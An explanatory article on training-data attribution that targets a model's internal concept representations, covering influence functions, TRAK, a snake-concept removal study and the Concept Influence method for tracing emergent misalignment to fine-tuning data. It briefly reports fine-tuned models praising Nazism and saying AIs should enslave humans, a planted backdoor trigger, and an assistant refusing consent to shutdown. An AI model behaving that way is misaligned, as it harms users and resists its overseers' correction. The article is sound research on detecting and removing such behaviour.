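# Training-data attribution that targets a model's internal concept representations

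## How a concept inside a model can be the target of attribution

Training-data attribution estimates how a model's behaviour would change if its developers removed, added or reweighted training examples. A language model begins as a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, and training changes them until the model predicts its training text well. Many documents affect the same weights, and the finished model contains no record of which document was responsible for what. Attribution methods try to reconstruct that link. Developers use them to debug models and select data. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) also mentions a commercial use, working out credit and payment for the people who hold rights in the data.

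Training-data attribution is usually used to find the documents that made a particular reply likely. It can also target a concept the model represents internally, such as cruelty or flattery, to find the documents that strengthened it.

Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, give an example where the choice of target matters. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, an open language model with about seven billion weights, by continuing its training on a smaller, more specialised dataset. Half of the answers in that dataset gave extreme or fabricated opinions. When they then asked the model how to get revenge on someone who had hurt the user deeply, it recommended a black-market weapon and added remarks about identity verification, privacy and freedom-of-speech laws. Anyone repairing this model would want to find the documents that made it cruel. When Kowal and colleagues attributed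 the text of the reply, the highest-scoring themes among the training documents included legal terms, tax relief and culinary experiences. When they instead attributed a number that tracks an "evil" trait inside the network, the top themes were slavery and historical oppression, conspiracy theories and criminality. This is only one reply, reported by the people who proposed the method, but it illustrates what they hope to gain by changing the target.

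### The measurement function

Every attribution method is used to explain how some number computed from a model depends on the training data. This number is written φ(θ), where θ is the full list of the model's weights and φ is called the measurement function.

Attribution commonly uses a token-likelihood target. A language model processes text in short pieces called tokens and assigns a probability to each possible next token. The target is the sum of the log-probabilities of a completion's tokens, given a prompt. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) used this measurement on models of up to 52 billion weights. In one query, an AI assistant refused to consent to being shut down, and φ was the log-probability of that exact refusal.

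Mathematically, φ does not have to be tied to a text. Grosse and colleagues derive their formula for any measurable quantity that depends on the weights. Kowal and colleagues require only that φ be differentiable, so that a small change in the weights produces a predictable small change in φ. In *TRAK*, Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023) also let the user choose the output function and say that the right choice depends on the setting. A concept target therefore can set φ to a score for how strongly a concept is present in the model's internal state.

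Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, tested how much the choice of φ matters, starting with a simple classifier of clothing images for which influence could be computed exactly. They replaced the loss on a query (the training penalty for a poor prediction) with the raw score that the classifier gives to a class, and held everything else fixed. The exact ranking of the training examples changed. Two attribution methods can therefore disagree without either being wrong, because they may measure influence on different quantities.

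They then fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a newer model from the same family, on school science questions with written explanations, after corrupting some of the answers and some of the explanations. The task was to find the corrupted examples, scored by the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect. On corrupted answers, targets based only on the answer token scored between 0.64 and 0.94, while a target based only on the explanation scored 0.11 to 0.13. The order reversed on corrupted explanations. With the simplest estimator, the explanation target scored 0.596 and an answer-based one scored 0.242. All of these targets are defined on the model's output, so the experiment is no evidence for concept targets in particular, but it is evidence against treating the loss on a query as a neutral default.

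### From a measurement to a ranking of documents

The direct way to measure a document's effect on φ is to remove the document, retrain the model and see how φ changes. Doing this for each of millions of documents would take millions of training runs. Influence functions, which Koh and Liang brought from robust statistics into deep learning in 2017, estimate the change in φ from the already trained model.

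The derivation is short. Let L(z, θ) be the loss on document z. Training looks for the weights that make the average loss over all documents as small as possible. Now add a little extra weight ε on one document z, so that training minimises the average loss plus ε·L(z, θ). The best weights shift slightly, and to a first approximation the shift is −H⁻¹∇L(z) for each unit of ε. Multiplying this shift by the sensitivity of φ to the weights gives the influence of z on φ:

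I(z) = −∇φᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

The factor ∇L(z) is the gradient of the document's loss, the direction in weight space along which that loss rises fastest. The minus sign reverses it, giving the direction in which the document pushes the weights. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how the training loss curves around the current weights. Its inverse adjusts the push for the rest of the training set. TheRESULTING weight change is small in directions where the training loss rises steeply and larger in directions where it is flat. ∇φ is the rate at which the measurement φ changes with each weight. A document scores high when its adjusted push moves the weights in a direction that raises φ.

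A positive score therefore means that more weight on the document raises the measurement. Grosse and colleagues use this convention, and removal is the same calculation with the sign of ε reversed. Signs differ between papers, though. Sindlinger and colleagues estimate how removing a document changes the loss, and their formula has no minus sign. Kowal and colleagues include the minus sign in their general formula but omit it in the version for concepts. Read literally, the concept version would give the highest scores to documents that weaken the concept. Comparing rankings between papers therefore requires checking the sign convention of each.

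The Hessian, H, is the difficult part, because for a model with 52 billion weights it would have about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries, which no computer could store, let alone invert. Grosse and colleagues replace it with an approximation called EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature). They start from the Gauss-Newton Hessian, a simplified version that leaves out the curvature of the network itself and so never has negative curvature. Then they treat each layer separately and assume that the numbers flowing into it are independent of the gradients flowing back, which lets them replace one enormous matrix with two small ones. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the enormous matrix would have about 280 trillion entries, while each of the small ones has about 17 million. The independence assumption distorts the amount of curvature along each direction, so the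 "eigenvalue correction" re-estimates those amounts from actual gradients without changing the directions. Adding a small constant to every eigenvalue, called damping, keeps the inversion stable.

Studies differ on whether the quality of this approximation affects the rankings. In *Better Hessians Matter*, Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025) found that more faithful curvature consistently gave better influence scores on small networks trained to recognise handwritten digits, and that the eigenvalues the correction repairs were the largest source of error. Sindlinger and colleagues, who used compressed gradients on language models of the GPT-2 type, saw no clear benefit from the correction and left it out. Both findings may well be right, because the networks are so different. Treating weight matrices separately can also lose information. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), which traces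 attention heads to their training data, fits EK-FAC jointly to two of a head's matrices to keep the correlations between them.

TRAK, the method of Park and colleagues, avoids the full Hessian by replacing the network with its linear approximation around the trained weights. Each example's gradient then serves as its input features. These gradients have as many entries as the model has weights, so TRAK compresses them with a random projection that roughly preserves their inner products. This leaves a logistic regression of manageable size, and statisticians have long had a good formula for how leaving out one example affects such a regression. TRAK averages the result over several models trained on random subsets of the data and sets small scores to zero. In their tests, it matched the accuracy of methods that retrain thousands of models while using less than a hundredth of the compute.

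A third method avoids the Hessian. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) considers a distribution of plausible weights around the trained ones and measures both the loss on document z and the value of φ across that distribution. The influence of z is the negative covariance of the two. If φ tends to be high where the loss on z is low, the document supports the behaviour. Here too, φ can be any observable of the model.

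To apply influence functions to a target φ, one computes ∇φᵀH⁻¹ once and then multiplies it by the gradient of each training document. Using a concept instead of a sentence as the target changes only the first step. The second step takes most of the compute, because computing gradients for an entire pretraining corpus would take as much compute as the pretraining did.

All of these scores are predictions, and there are reasons to doubt them. The derivation assumes that training has reached a unique minimum of the loss, but training of large networks stops well before that. Grosse and colleagues therefore interpret their scores more locally, as describing how the weights would move if one lowered the loss on z while penalising any departure from the current weights and outputs. They do not address how well this local interpretation captures the training phenomena of interest. Sindlinger and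 colleagues add that the effect of removing a single example is very sensitive to randomness in training and does not capture the combined effect of groups of examples.

For this reason, the more convincing studies retrain the model. Park and colleagues trained models on 100 random halves of a dataset and checked whether the summed scores predicted which halves would produce a high φ. In the simpler filter-and-retrain test, researchers remove the top-ranked examples, retrain, and check whether the behaviour changes more than it does after random removal. Li and colleagues filtered training data this way for a science model with a planted backdoor, a trigger that made it give wrong answers in certain contexts. Removing the top-ranked 10% of the data for the raw score of the answer token cut the trigger's success rate from 80.9% to about 5%, with little change in accuracy on clean questions.

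### Reading a concept from activations

A neural network processes its input in layers, and each layer computes a vector of numbers called activations. A language model computes one such vector at every layer for every token, typically with several thousand entries. Individual entries may not mean anything to a person, but a good deal of evidence suggests that particular directions in the space of activations correspond to recognisable concepts. A concept reading is any rule that turns activations into a score for how strongly a concept is present.

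The simplest rule is a probe, a small classifier, usually linear, that learns to detect the concept from activations. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) uses a probe to find a concept's direction in activation space. To find the direction for "striped" in an image classifier, an analyst runs photographs of striped things and a set of random photographs through the network, then trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations at one layer. The concept activation vector is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points towards the striped side. The analyst chooses the concept, which need not be a label the network learned, and 30 images from a search engine are sometimes enough.

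Kim and colleagues used these vectors to study outputs, measuring how much the score for "zebra" would rise if the activations moved slightly towards "striped". Attribution that targets a concept instead uses the training data to explain the activations' projection on the vector.

Steering directions come from attempts to control models. A steering direction is a vector that one adds to a model's activations while it runs, to make it show more of some trait. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) summarises the usual methods. The simplest takes the difference between the model's activations on two contrasting prompts. A more reliable method averages this difference over many pairs. For personality traits, *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control* (2026) uses some prompts that bring the trait out and others that suppress it. After a second model discards answers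 that are incoherent or out of character, the method subtracts the average activations of one group from those of the other. The result is a direction much like a probe's, but it is judged by whether adding it changes what the model does rather than by how well it separates examples.

Both methods require someone to name the concept beforehand, but a sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not. An SAE is a second, smaller network that learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few of them. Researchers label the features afterwards by looking at the texts on which they are active. They can measure a feature from the autoencoder's output or, more simply, by projecting the activations onto the feature's direction. The projection is often the more convenient target because the autoencoder's output is usually exactly zero when the feature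 is off, and then it has no gradient.

### The concept target

Probes, steering directions and SAE features all supply a vector v. Kowal and colleagues define the concept score on an input x as the projection of the activations at layer ℓ on that vector:

f_v(x; θ) = ⟨v, a_ℓ(x; θ)⟩

Here a_ℓ(x; θ) is the activation vector, and the angle brackets mean multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the products. The score is large when the activation vector has a large component in the direction of v. Setting φ = f_v in the influence formula gives each document's influence on the concept.

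Let J(x) be the table that records how each activation at layer ℓ responds to each weight. The gradient of this score is then ∇f_v = J(x)ᵀv. For the weights up to layer ℓ, the gradient of a token-likelihood target is J(x)ᵀg, where g records how the log-probability of the reply responds to each activation. Both gradients use the same table, but only g depends on the exact tokens of the reply. A concept target is therefore less tied to wording, although the input's wording still affects the gradient through J(x).

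Layers above ℓ cannot affect activations computed before them, so their part of the gradient is zero. Because EK-FAC treats layers separately, they add nothing to the score. A document that left the representation of cruelty unchanged but trained later layers to act on it would therefore get no credit from a concept target, though it might well be the document that made the model dangerous. The earlier the target layer, the more of this kind of learning it misses. Kowal and colleagues read at layer 20 in Qwen and layer 16 in Llama, another open model. *Persona Matters* (2026), a study of steering, uses one layer, about halfway up, for every trait.

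Researchers must also choose the inputs on which to measure the concept. Kowal and colleagues use the fine-tuned model's own replies, have another model rank them by how evil they are, and average the gradients over the top few. These replies stay fixed, so the formula estimates how the activations on a given cruel reply would change under different training data. It does not account for the possibility that a differently trained model might have written a kind reply instead. A change in the concept score should come with a change in behaviour, but the definition does not guarantee it.

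A reply has many tokens, which leaves the question of where in the text to read. *Persona Matters* builds its directions in three ways, averaging over the tokens of the prompt, averaging over those of the response, or using only the last token of the prompt. The same options exist when the direction serves as a target. With n inputs, and T tokens in each, an average over everything is

φ(θ) = (1/nT) Σ_i Σ_t ⟨v, a_ℓ,t(x_i; θ)⟩

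where a_ℓ,t is the activation vector at token t. Averaging dilutes the peculiarities of any one input. It may also dilute the concept, if the concept is present at only a few tokens.

Finally, the derivation holds v constant while the weights change, which is a frozen reading. But a retrained model may represent the concept along a slightly different direction. A refitted reading would find the direction again in each new model. In one of its experiments on image models, *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?* (2026) removes every picture of one individual animal, refits the probe, and records how much better or worse the probe detects a biological concept. This measures whether the concept can still be found, while a frozen reading measures whether the activations have moved along a direction chosen in advance, so the two can give different answers about the same removal.

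### A worked example with two documents

An invented model with only two weights illustrates the effect of changing the target. The first weight mostly controls wording, and the second mostly controls an idea, for example that other people's suffering does not matter. The model has given a cruel reply. Its training set contains document A, which is harmless but shares many words with the reply, and document B, which expresses the idea in quite different words. Training on A pushes the weights along (1, 0), and training on B pushes them along (0, 1).

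To keep the arithmetic simple, let H be the identity matrix, which makes no adjustment for curvature. A document's influence is then the dot product of the target's gradient and the document's push. The log-probability of the reply has gradient (3, 1), because it depends mainly on the weight that governs the reply's particular words. Document A scores 3 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 3 and document B scores 3 × 0 + 1 × 1 = 1, so attribution to the text ranks A, the harmless document, first.

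If the target is instead a concept score with gradient (0.2, 2), document A scores 0.2 and document B scores 2, so the ranking reverses even though the documents and the model are the same. Giving document A an extra weight of 0.01 would raise the log-probability of the reply by 0.03 but the concept score by only 0.002.

This result depends on the direction v representing cruelty. Suppose the examples used to find v differed in vocabulary as well as in cruelty, and v captured the vocabulary. The score is still labeled "cruelty", but its gradient is now (2, 0.2). Document A scores 2 and document B scores 0.2, so A again ranks above B.

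| Target | Gradient | Score of A (same words) | Score of B (same idea) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of the reply | (3, 1) | 3 | 1 |
| Concept score, direction tracks the idea | (0.2, 2) | 0.2 | 2 |
| Concept score, direction tracks vocabulary | (2, 0.2) | 2 | 0.2 |

Scores can be compared only within a row, because log-probabilities and concept scores have different units. Doubling the length of v would double both scores in its row without changing the ranking. The gradient J(x)ᵀv is linear in v, so a mixture of directions gives the same mixture of scores. For example, a direction halfway between the good one and the bad one has gradient (1.1, 1.1), and the two documents tie.

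Curvature can also reverse a ranking. Suppose the loss curves four times as steeply along the first weight as along the second, as it might if nearly every training document depends on wording. The inverse Hessian then divides the first coordinate by four. For the text target, document A falls from 3 to 0.75 and document B stays at 1, so B now leads even though the target is still the text. In the clothing-image experiment of Li and colleagues, rankings with the inverse Hessian were nearly uncorrelated with those from a single uncorrected training step. A study that reports a different ranking for a concept target is therefore informative only if it treated H the same way for both targets. Gradient length also affects the ranking. Both pushes in the example have length one, but gradients from real documents vary widely in length, so Sindlinger and colleagues rescale them all to the same length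 to keep a few outliers from dominating the list.

The bad direction in the third row is plausible. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) points out that positive and negative prompts often differ in length, syntax, vocabulary and answer format as well as in the intended concept, so the difference between them may encode any of these. Kim and colleagues found a similar problem with images: when they sorted pictures of stripes by a direction for "CEO", the top three were pinstripes. They also warn that even a randomly chosen set of pictures yields a vector, and they propose fitting the direction many times, typically 500, and keeping the concept only if its measured effect on the output is consistent. This test screens out meaningless directions but would not screen out one that reliably tracks vocabulary. Even a direction that separates examples well may mislead about causes. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder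 Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) reports that the change a probe implies can differ in size and even in sign from the effect of intervening on the feature.

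## A probe for snakes in an image classifier

In *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data*, one of the earliest attempts to trace a learned concept to its training data, Konz, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) tried to find which photographs had led the hidden layers of an image classifier to represent snakes. When they removed the highest-scoring photographs and retrained, the concept was as easy to detect as before. They concluded that networks learn a concept from many examples at once. But they would have got the same result if their ranking of the photographs was poor, or if their measure of the concept could not detect its loss.

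### From a probe to a ranking of photographs

The classifiers were ResNet-18s, small networks by current standards. Konz and colleagues took a random tenth of each class in ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million pictures in 1,000 classes. This gave them about 128,000 pictures for training and 5,000 for validation. They trained 20 networks on the same pictures, changing only the random seed. Each network classified about 45% of the validation pictures correctly, which the researchers considered good enough for the networks to contain meaningful concepts.

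They then chose a hidden layer, froze the network up to that point, discarded everything above it and fitted a linear probe to the layer's activations. The truncated network and the probe together make a new classifier that answers a single question, for example whether a picture shows a snake. Konz and colleagues ran TRAK, the attribution method based on compressed gradients, on this combined classifier. TRAK gives a score to each pair of a training picture z and a validation picture x, and they averaged over the whole validation set V:

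τ_c(z) = (1/|V|) Σ_{x∈V} τ(x, z; g∘f_ℓ)

Here f_ℓ is the network up to layer ℓ, g is the probe, and τ(x, z; g∘f_ℓ) is the importance of z to the combined classifier's answer on x. TRAK combined the results from all 20 networks, each with its own probe. Using only five networks gave similar results.

The snake probe's training set contained every picture in the reduced dataset from ImageNet's 17 snake classes, plus an equal number of other pictures. That made 4,374 pictures for fitting the probe and 170 for testing it.

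The other concept was a transition from fine detail to smoothness, such as fur against a blurred background. It comes from *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021), which describes a family of neurons in InceptionV1, another vision model, that respond to such transitions. Konz and colleagues collected the ImageNet pictures that activated these neurons most strongly, the top 0.001%, because the transition was clear only at a very high threshold. Adding an equal number of other pictures gave them 362 for fitting the probe and 20 for testing it. They worried that the probe might just detect edges, so they trained a second probe to tell these pictures from pictures of ordinary object boundaries. It was right about 75 to 90% of the time, depending on the layer. This suggests that the networks represent something more specific than an edge, although this test set also had only 20 pictures.

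The top-ranked pictures changed with depth. In the first of the network's four blocks of layers, the top pictures for "snake" had textures common on snakes. In deeper blocks they showed whole snakes, and the probe became steadily more accurate. For the frequency concept, the top pictures included pomegranate seeds on a flat background in a very early layer, the stitching of a baseball in the first block, and fur on a smooth background in the third. The frequency probe did best in the middle of the network.

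This progression from textures to objects is weak evidence that the rankings are right, although it matches what researchers already believed about image classifiers. Some of the lowest-scoring pictures for the frequency concept also contained clear transitions. Park and colleagues, who developed TRAK, warn that inspecting top-ranked examples is subjective and unreliable, because two pictures can look alike without either having much influence on how a model treats the other.

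### The removal test

Konz and colleagues therefore ran a filter-and-retrain test. They removed the 100, 1,000 or 10,000 highest-scoring pictures for a concept, retrained the networks from scratch and fitted new probes to the third block. The probes' accuracy did not change for either concept, even with 10,000 pictures removed (about 8% of the training set).

They repeated the test with sparse probes, which can use only a few of the layer's activations. Halfway through fitting, they set all but the k largest entries of the probe's vector to zero and kept them at zero. An ordinary probe can compensate for damage to one activation by drawing on hundreds of others, so a sparse probe might be more sensitive to removing the top pictures. The sparse probes were less accurate to begin with, but the removal did not make them worse.

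Konz and colleagues described concept learning as "convergent" on a conference poster that December, meaning that it still happens when examples are removed and gives much the same result in separate training runs. In the full paper, they report only some evidence for this and acknowledge that the study was limited to one network architecture, two concepts and one attribution method.

The test for the frequency concept had little chance of detecting an effect because it used only 20 pictures. With so few, accuracy can change only in steps of five percentage points, and a probe that gets 18 right could have a true accuracy anywhere from about 70% to 97%. Konz and colleagues note that probes for the same network scored identically however many pictures they had removed, and attribute this to the small test set. The snake result is stronger evidence because it used 170 test pictures. For a probe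 that is right 90% of the time, that gives a standard error of about 2.3 points, so a fall of ten points would have been visible.

The snake concept has a different drawback because the networks were trained on all 17 snake classes, and this training directly pushed them to separate snakes from everything else. Attributing the concept in a deep layer is therefore close to attributing the network's output for those classes. A concept that appears in no label, like cruelty in a language model, might depend on its training data quite differently.

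### Why removal might have had no effect

Konz and colleagues favour the explanation that the concept is diffuse, with many pictures each contributing a little. They point out that the pictures used to fit the probe had mostly similar attribution scores, and if all examples matter equally, losing a fraction of them should do little harm. This explanation contradicts an assumption behind much attribution research, that one can trace a behaviour to a small fraction of the corpus. *LMD3* (2024), a study of language models, calls this assumption the "data attribution hypothesis".

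The number of snake pictures makes this explanation harder to accept in its simplest form. Half of the 4,374 pictures for the snake probe showed snakes, so the training set contained only about 2,190 snake pictures. Removing the 10,000 highest-ranked pictures would have removed all of them if snakes had filled the top of the ranking. If many snake pictures remained, then thousands of pictures of other things outranked them, which casts doubt on the ranking. If few remained, the networks could still separate snakes from other objects after seeing hardly any snakes, which casts doubt on the measurement. Konz and colleagues do not report how many of the removed pictures showed snakes, although counting them would require no further training.

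There are several reasons to doubt the ranking. TRAK needs a label for every picture, and Konz and colleagues used one of the trained probes to label both the training and validation pictures "snake" or "not snake". The gradient for each training picture therefore came from the snake classification task, but the networks had learned by sorting pictures into 1,000 classes. In the influence formula, ∇L(z) has to be the gradient of the loss that trained the network, because removing z removes that gradient's effect on the network. A photograph that helped the network distinguish a cobra from a viper may have contributed a lot to its representation of snakes, but the gradient from the snake task doesn't reflect that distinction.

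Averaging over the validation set may have made the problem worse, because only 85 of its 5,000 pictures came from the snake classes. A training picture could therefore score well by making the probe more confident that dogs and teapots are not snakes.

TRAK also has limits. When Park and colleagues checked its predictions by retraining networks on ImageNet, also with ResNet-18s, the rank correlation with the real outcomes was only 0.188, where 1 would be perfect, even though they used 100 networks to compute the scores. That was still well above the 0.037 they obtained from influence functions. Konz and colleagues also varied only the seed between networks, so they lost the help with redundant pictures that TRAK usually gets from training each network on a random subset of the data.

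Tong, Zou and colleagues (2026) analysed TRAK mathematically in *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong*. They found that it can badly distort the exact order of the examples but does separate highly influential ones from weakly influential ones. Their main proofs cover models with fewer weights than training examples, but a ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, far more than the 128,000 pictures here. If the result still applies, TRAK should have found a small set of crucial snake pictures had one existed, so the null result would be modest evidence for diffuse learning. The order among thousands of nearly equal pictures would also be mostly noise.

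Even accurate individual scores might select the wrong group. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) notes that high-scoring examples tend to resemble each other, so the top k are redundant and give diminishing returns. *Most Influential Subset Selection* (2024) finds that ranking examples once and removing them from the top can miss the group whose removal changes a model most, because the examples' joint effect is not the sum of their separate effects.

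The remaining explanation is that the probe might have built a usable representation of snakes from scales, coils and other general features, even if the retrained network no longer had a specific one. Konz and colleagues refitted the probe after retraining, so it could find a concept even if retraining had moved it to another direction. They kept the probe's training set the same throughout, so the probe could still learn from any snake pictures they had removed from the network's training data.

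*What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?*, which cites the snake study as its closest predecessor, shows how easily a probe can do this. It examines networks that tell individual gorillas apart and finds that a probe for sex needs only 46 training pictures, one per animal, to separate males from females well. Sex was about as easy to detect before a network had trained on gorilla identities. Removing pictures from that training might therefore not have changed the probe's accuracy, even if those pictures were important to what the network learned about gorillas.

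### Experiments that would separate the explanations

Konz and colleagues do not report a comparison with random removal, but it would add little here because accuracy did not fall even after they removed the top pictures. A positive control would be more useful. The obvious one is to remove every snake picture from the networks' training data, which should weaken the concept if the test can detect anything.

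Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *A Data-Based Perspective on Transfer Learning*, had already shown that such a test can work with a refitted reading. They trained 7,540 networks on random subsets of ImageNet's classes and estimated each class's influence on a new task by comparing networks trained with and without it. They then removed the most influential classes, retrained, froze the network and fitted a new final layer. Accuracy fell much further than after removing random classes, so refitting does not always hide the effect of lost data. But they removed whole classes, because they expected one class to matter little when others resemble it. ImageNet has more than 100 breeds of dog, and losing one may change nothing even if losing all of them would. The 17 snake classes could also stand in for one another.

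Researchers could test whether the ranking was at fault by retraining on random subsets of the pictures and checking whether the scores predict how well each network represents snakes. Every attribution method needs this check. MAGIC, a newer method, differentiates through every step of training to compute an exact first-order derivative for that run, but *MathaMAGICal* (2026) points out that researchers still have to retrain to learn whether its scores predict the effect of removing data. A ranking that passed the check could then replace the original one in the removal test.

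Testing the effect of refitting is harder, because a frozen reading makes little sense between networks that started from different seeds. Konz and colleagues explain why in an appendix. Suppose one network's activations are a rotated copy of another's, a₁ = Ua₂, and the probe vectors differ by the same rotation, v₁ = Uv₂. Then

v₁ᵀa₁ = v₂ᵀUᵀUa₂ = v₂ᵀa₂

so both probes give the same answers although their vectors may point in quite different directions. Applying v₂ to the first network would give a meaningless number. One remedy is to start both training runs from the same partly trained network, so that the axes have less opportunity to drift apart.

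| Experiment | If many snake pictures contribute equally | If the ranking was poor | If refitting hid the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove all snake pictures, refit the probe | Accuracy falls | Accuracy falls | Little change |
| Remove the top 1,000 pictures under a validated ranking, refit the probe | Little change | Accuracy falls | Little change |
| Remove the original top 1,000 from a shared starting point, keep the old direction | No more change than after removing 1,000 random snake pictures | No more change than after removing 1,000 random snake pictures | More change than after removing 1,000 random snake pictures |

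The explanations can also be true together, in which case the results would be less clear-cut than in the table.

A less compute-intensive way to make a refitted probe more informative is to limit what the probe itself can learn. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) trains a control probe alongside each real one, on a control task with its own labels, and subtracts the control's result. It also repeats the measurement with as little as 1/64 of the probe's training data. If removing snake pictures worsened the performance of a probe trained on 70 examples but not one trained on 4,374, that would suggest that the network's representation had deteriorated and the second probe's additional training data had compensated.

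*Concept-TRAK* (Park, Lai and colleagues, 2025) adapts TRAK to image generators and evaluates it without retraining, by testing whether it retrieves training pictures that contain the target concept. The researchers trained a generator on coloured shapes but withheld red triangles, then had it generate one. When they attributed the image's redness or triangular shape, 85% of the top ten training pictures had the right property, compared with at most 50% for methods that attribute the whole image.

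However, the pictures that match a concept are not necessarily the ones that produced it. In the original TRAK study, Park and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on short texts and traced the facts it had learned back to those texts. Removing the texts that stated the facts lowered the model's accuracy on them by 12%, while removing the texts that TRAK ranked highest lowered it by 34%, even though many of these did not state the facts.

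## Concept Influence: tracing misaligned behaviour to fine-tuning data

The snake classifier learned from more than a hundred thousand pictures, any of which might have contributed to the concept. Attribution is easier in fine-tuning, because the dataset is small and researchers control exactly what it contains. Kowal and colleagues tested their method, Concept Influence, mainly in this setting. They used it to trace emergent misalignment, which is broadly harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on bad data from a narrow domain.

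### Emergent misalignment

Betley, Warncke and colleagues describe the effect in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026). They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with code, each paired with an answer that contained a security vulnerability and didn't mention it. The model learned to write insecure code, but its behaviour also changed outside programming. It asserted that AIs should enslave humans, gave illegal advice and praised Nazi ideology. About 20% of its answers to a set of selected questions were misaligned, compared with none from the original model. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models.

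Fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did fine-tuning on the same insecure code when the user had asked for vulnerabilities, for example to teach a class. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the apparent intent behind the answers matters more than the code itself.

Emergent misalignment is a hard test for attribution methods that target output text. A cruel answer about somebody's marriage shares almost no words with a faulty database query in the fine-tuning data, so a method that mostly matches wording should fail to connect them. The usual explanation is that the model already represents harmful characters from pretraining, and fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens one of them. This suggests using the representation of such a character as the attribution target.

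There is good evidence that such representations can control the behaviour. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues looked for sparse autoencoder features that became more active when they fine-tuned four open models on subtly harmful advice. Steering a well-behaved Gemma 3 model with one such feature made 62% of its answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning. Features drawn at random from the same pool almost never had an effect. However, a representation that controls misaligned behaviour can still be a poor guide to which training examples caused it.

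### How Kowal and colleagues compute it

Concept Influence replaces the gradient of the loss on a reply with the concept gradient ∇f_v and leaves the rest of the influence formula unchanged.

The direction v is a persona vector, a steering direction for a character trait. The method for computing it comes from *Persona Vectors* (Runjin Chen and colleagues, 2025) and compares the activations of selected answers. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) explains how the method selects them. It starts with a written description of the trait and a rubric for scoring it. A second model, the judge, scores every answer from 0 to 100 for how well it fits the intended character and for coherence, and only answers above a threshold on both scores are used to compute the vector.

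Kowal and colleagues measure the concept on the fine-tuned model's own replies that score highest for the trait. Using the top five replies instead of only the top one made little difference.

They estimate the EK-FAC factors from 5,000 training examples and use a damping constant of 0.001. They include only the attention layers, which move information between tokens, because these worked about as well as the other layers and needed much less memory. Computing influence from only some of the attention layers usually gave scores that correlated above 0.9 with the full calculation, but the correlation fell to between 0.6 and 0.7 on the medical and mathematical datasets when they used only every fifth or sixth layer. The main results use all the attention layers.

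The choice of layer complicates the comparison with ordinary influence. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers, and a concept target at layer 20 leaves out roughly the last eight, while ordinary influence uses all of them. If Concept Influence gives the better ranking, that could be because it targets a concept or because it excludes layers that mostly deal with word choice. Computing ordinary influence from the first 20 layers alone would help distinguish these explanations.

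The late layers can still be useful for this problem. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) compared loss gradients from only the last four blocks of two models that had become misaligned after training on insecure code. They measured how similar each training example's gradient was to the gradients of harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. A randomly chosen insecure example scored higher than a randomly chosen secure one 86.5% of the time in a Mistral model and 60.4% of the time in a Qwen model, compared with 50% by chance. The secure and insecure code were closely matched in form, so attribution to text can sometimes detect a connection that the wording doesn't show, although the Qwen result shows that this connection can be faint.

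### The removal test

Kowal and colleagues built four fine-tuning datasets, each half benign and half misaligned.

| Dataset | Example from the benign half | Example from the misaligned half |
|---|---|---|
| Opinions | Stays neutral on a political survey question | Invents statistics and a conspiracy theory |
| Medical advice | Warns a diabetic never to skip insulin | Suggests skipping every third dose |
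| Code | Passes user input to a database safely | Pastes user input straight into a database command |
| School mathematics | Adds 48 sales in April to half as many in May and gets 72 | Doubles the 48 instead of halving it and gets 144 |

They trained each model for one pass over the data using LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. They then ranked the examples by influence and retrained the models without the most influential ones, which should improve behaviour, or without the least influential ones, which should worsen it. A judge model scored the retrained models' answers from 0 to 100 for one of two traits, "evil" or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

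In every setting, removing the highest-scoring examples substantially lowered the trait score, which is more than the snake study achieved. Concept Influence also did better than ordinary influence functions for both traits on all four datasets. The advantage broadly held for Llama too, although insecure code did not make Llama misaligned, so there was no misalignment to remove. For sycophancy in Qwen, a projection-based method that takes less compute did better than Concept Influence on the opinions and medical advice datasets.

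The two targets produce quite different rankings, with scores from Concept Influence and ordinary influence correlating at only 0.37 to 0.45 on most of the datasets. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) found correlations of 0.75 to 0.85 between ordinary influence scores from training runs that differed only in their random seed. They used a different model and different data, but the gap suggests that changing the target does more than add noise.

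Kowal and colleagues make a weaker claim in their abstract than in their results. The abstract reports "comparable performance" to classical influence functions with much better scalability. This claim is probably weaker because it also covers the projection methods. Concept Influence takes as long to compute as ordinary influence, so only the projection methods can be more scalable, and their results were more mixed. Another reason may be the paper's experiment on real assistant conversations, in which Concept Influence did not win consistently. The claim of a win in every domain therefore applies to the synthetic datasets.

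### Why insecure code gave a tenfold difference

Qwen had an evil score near 1 after training on the full insecure-code dataset, but around 10 after training on only the 10–20% of examples with the highest influence. Kowal and colleagues take this as evidence that a small fraction of the data can dominate misalignment.

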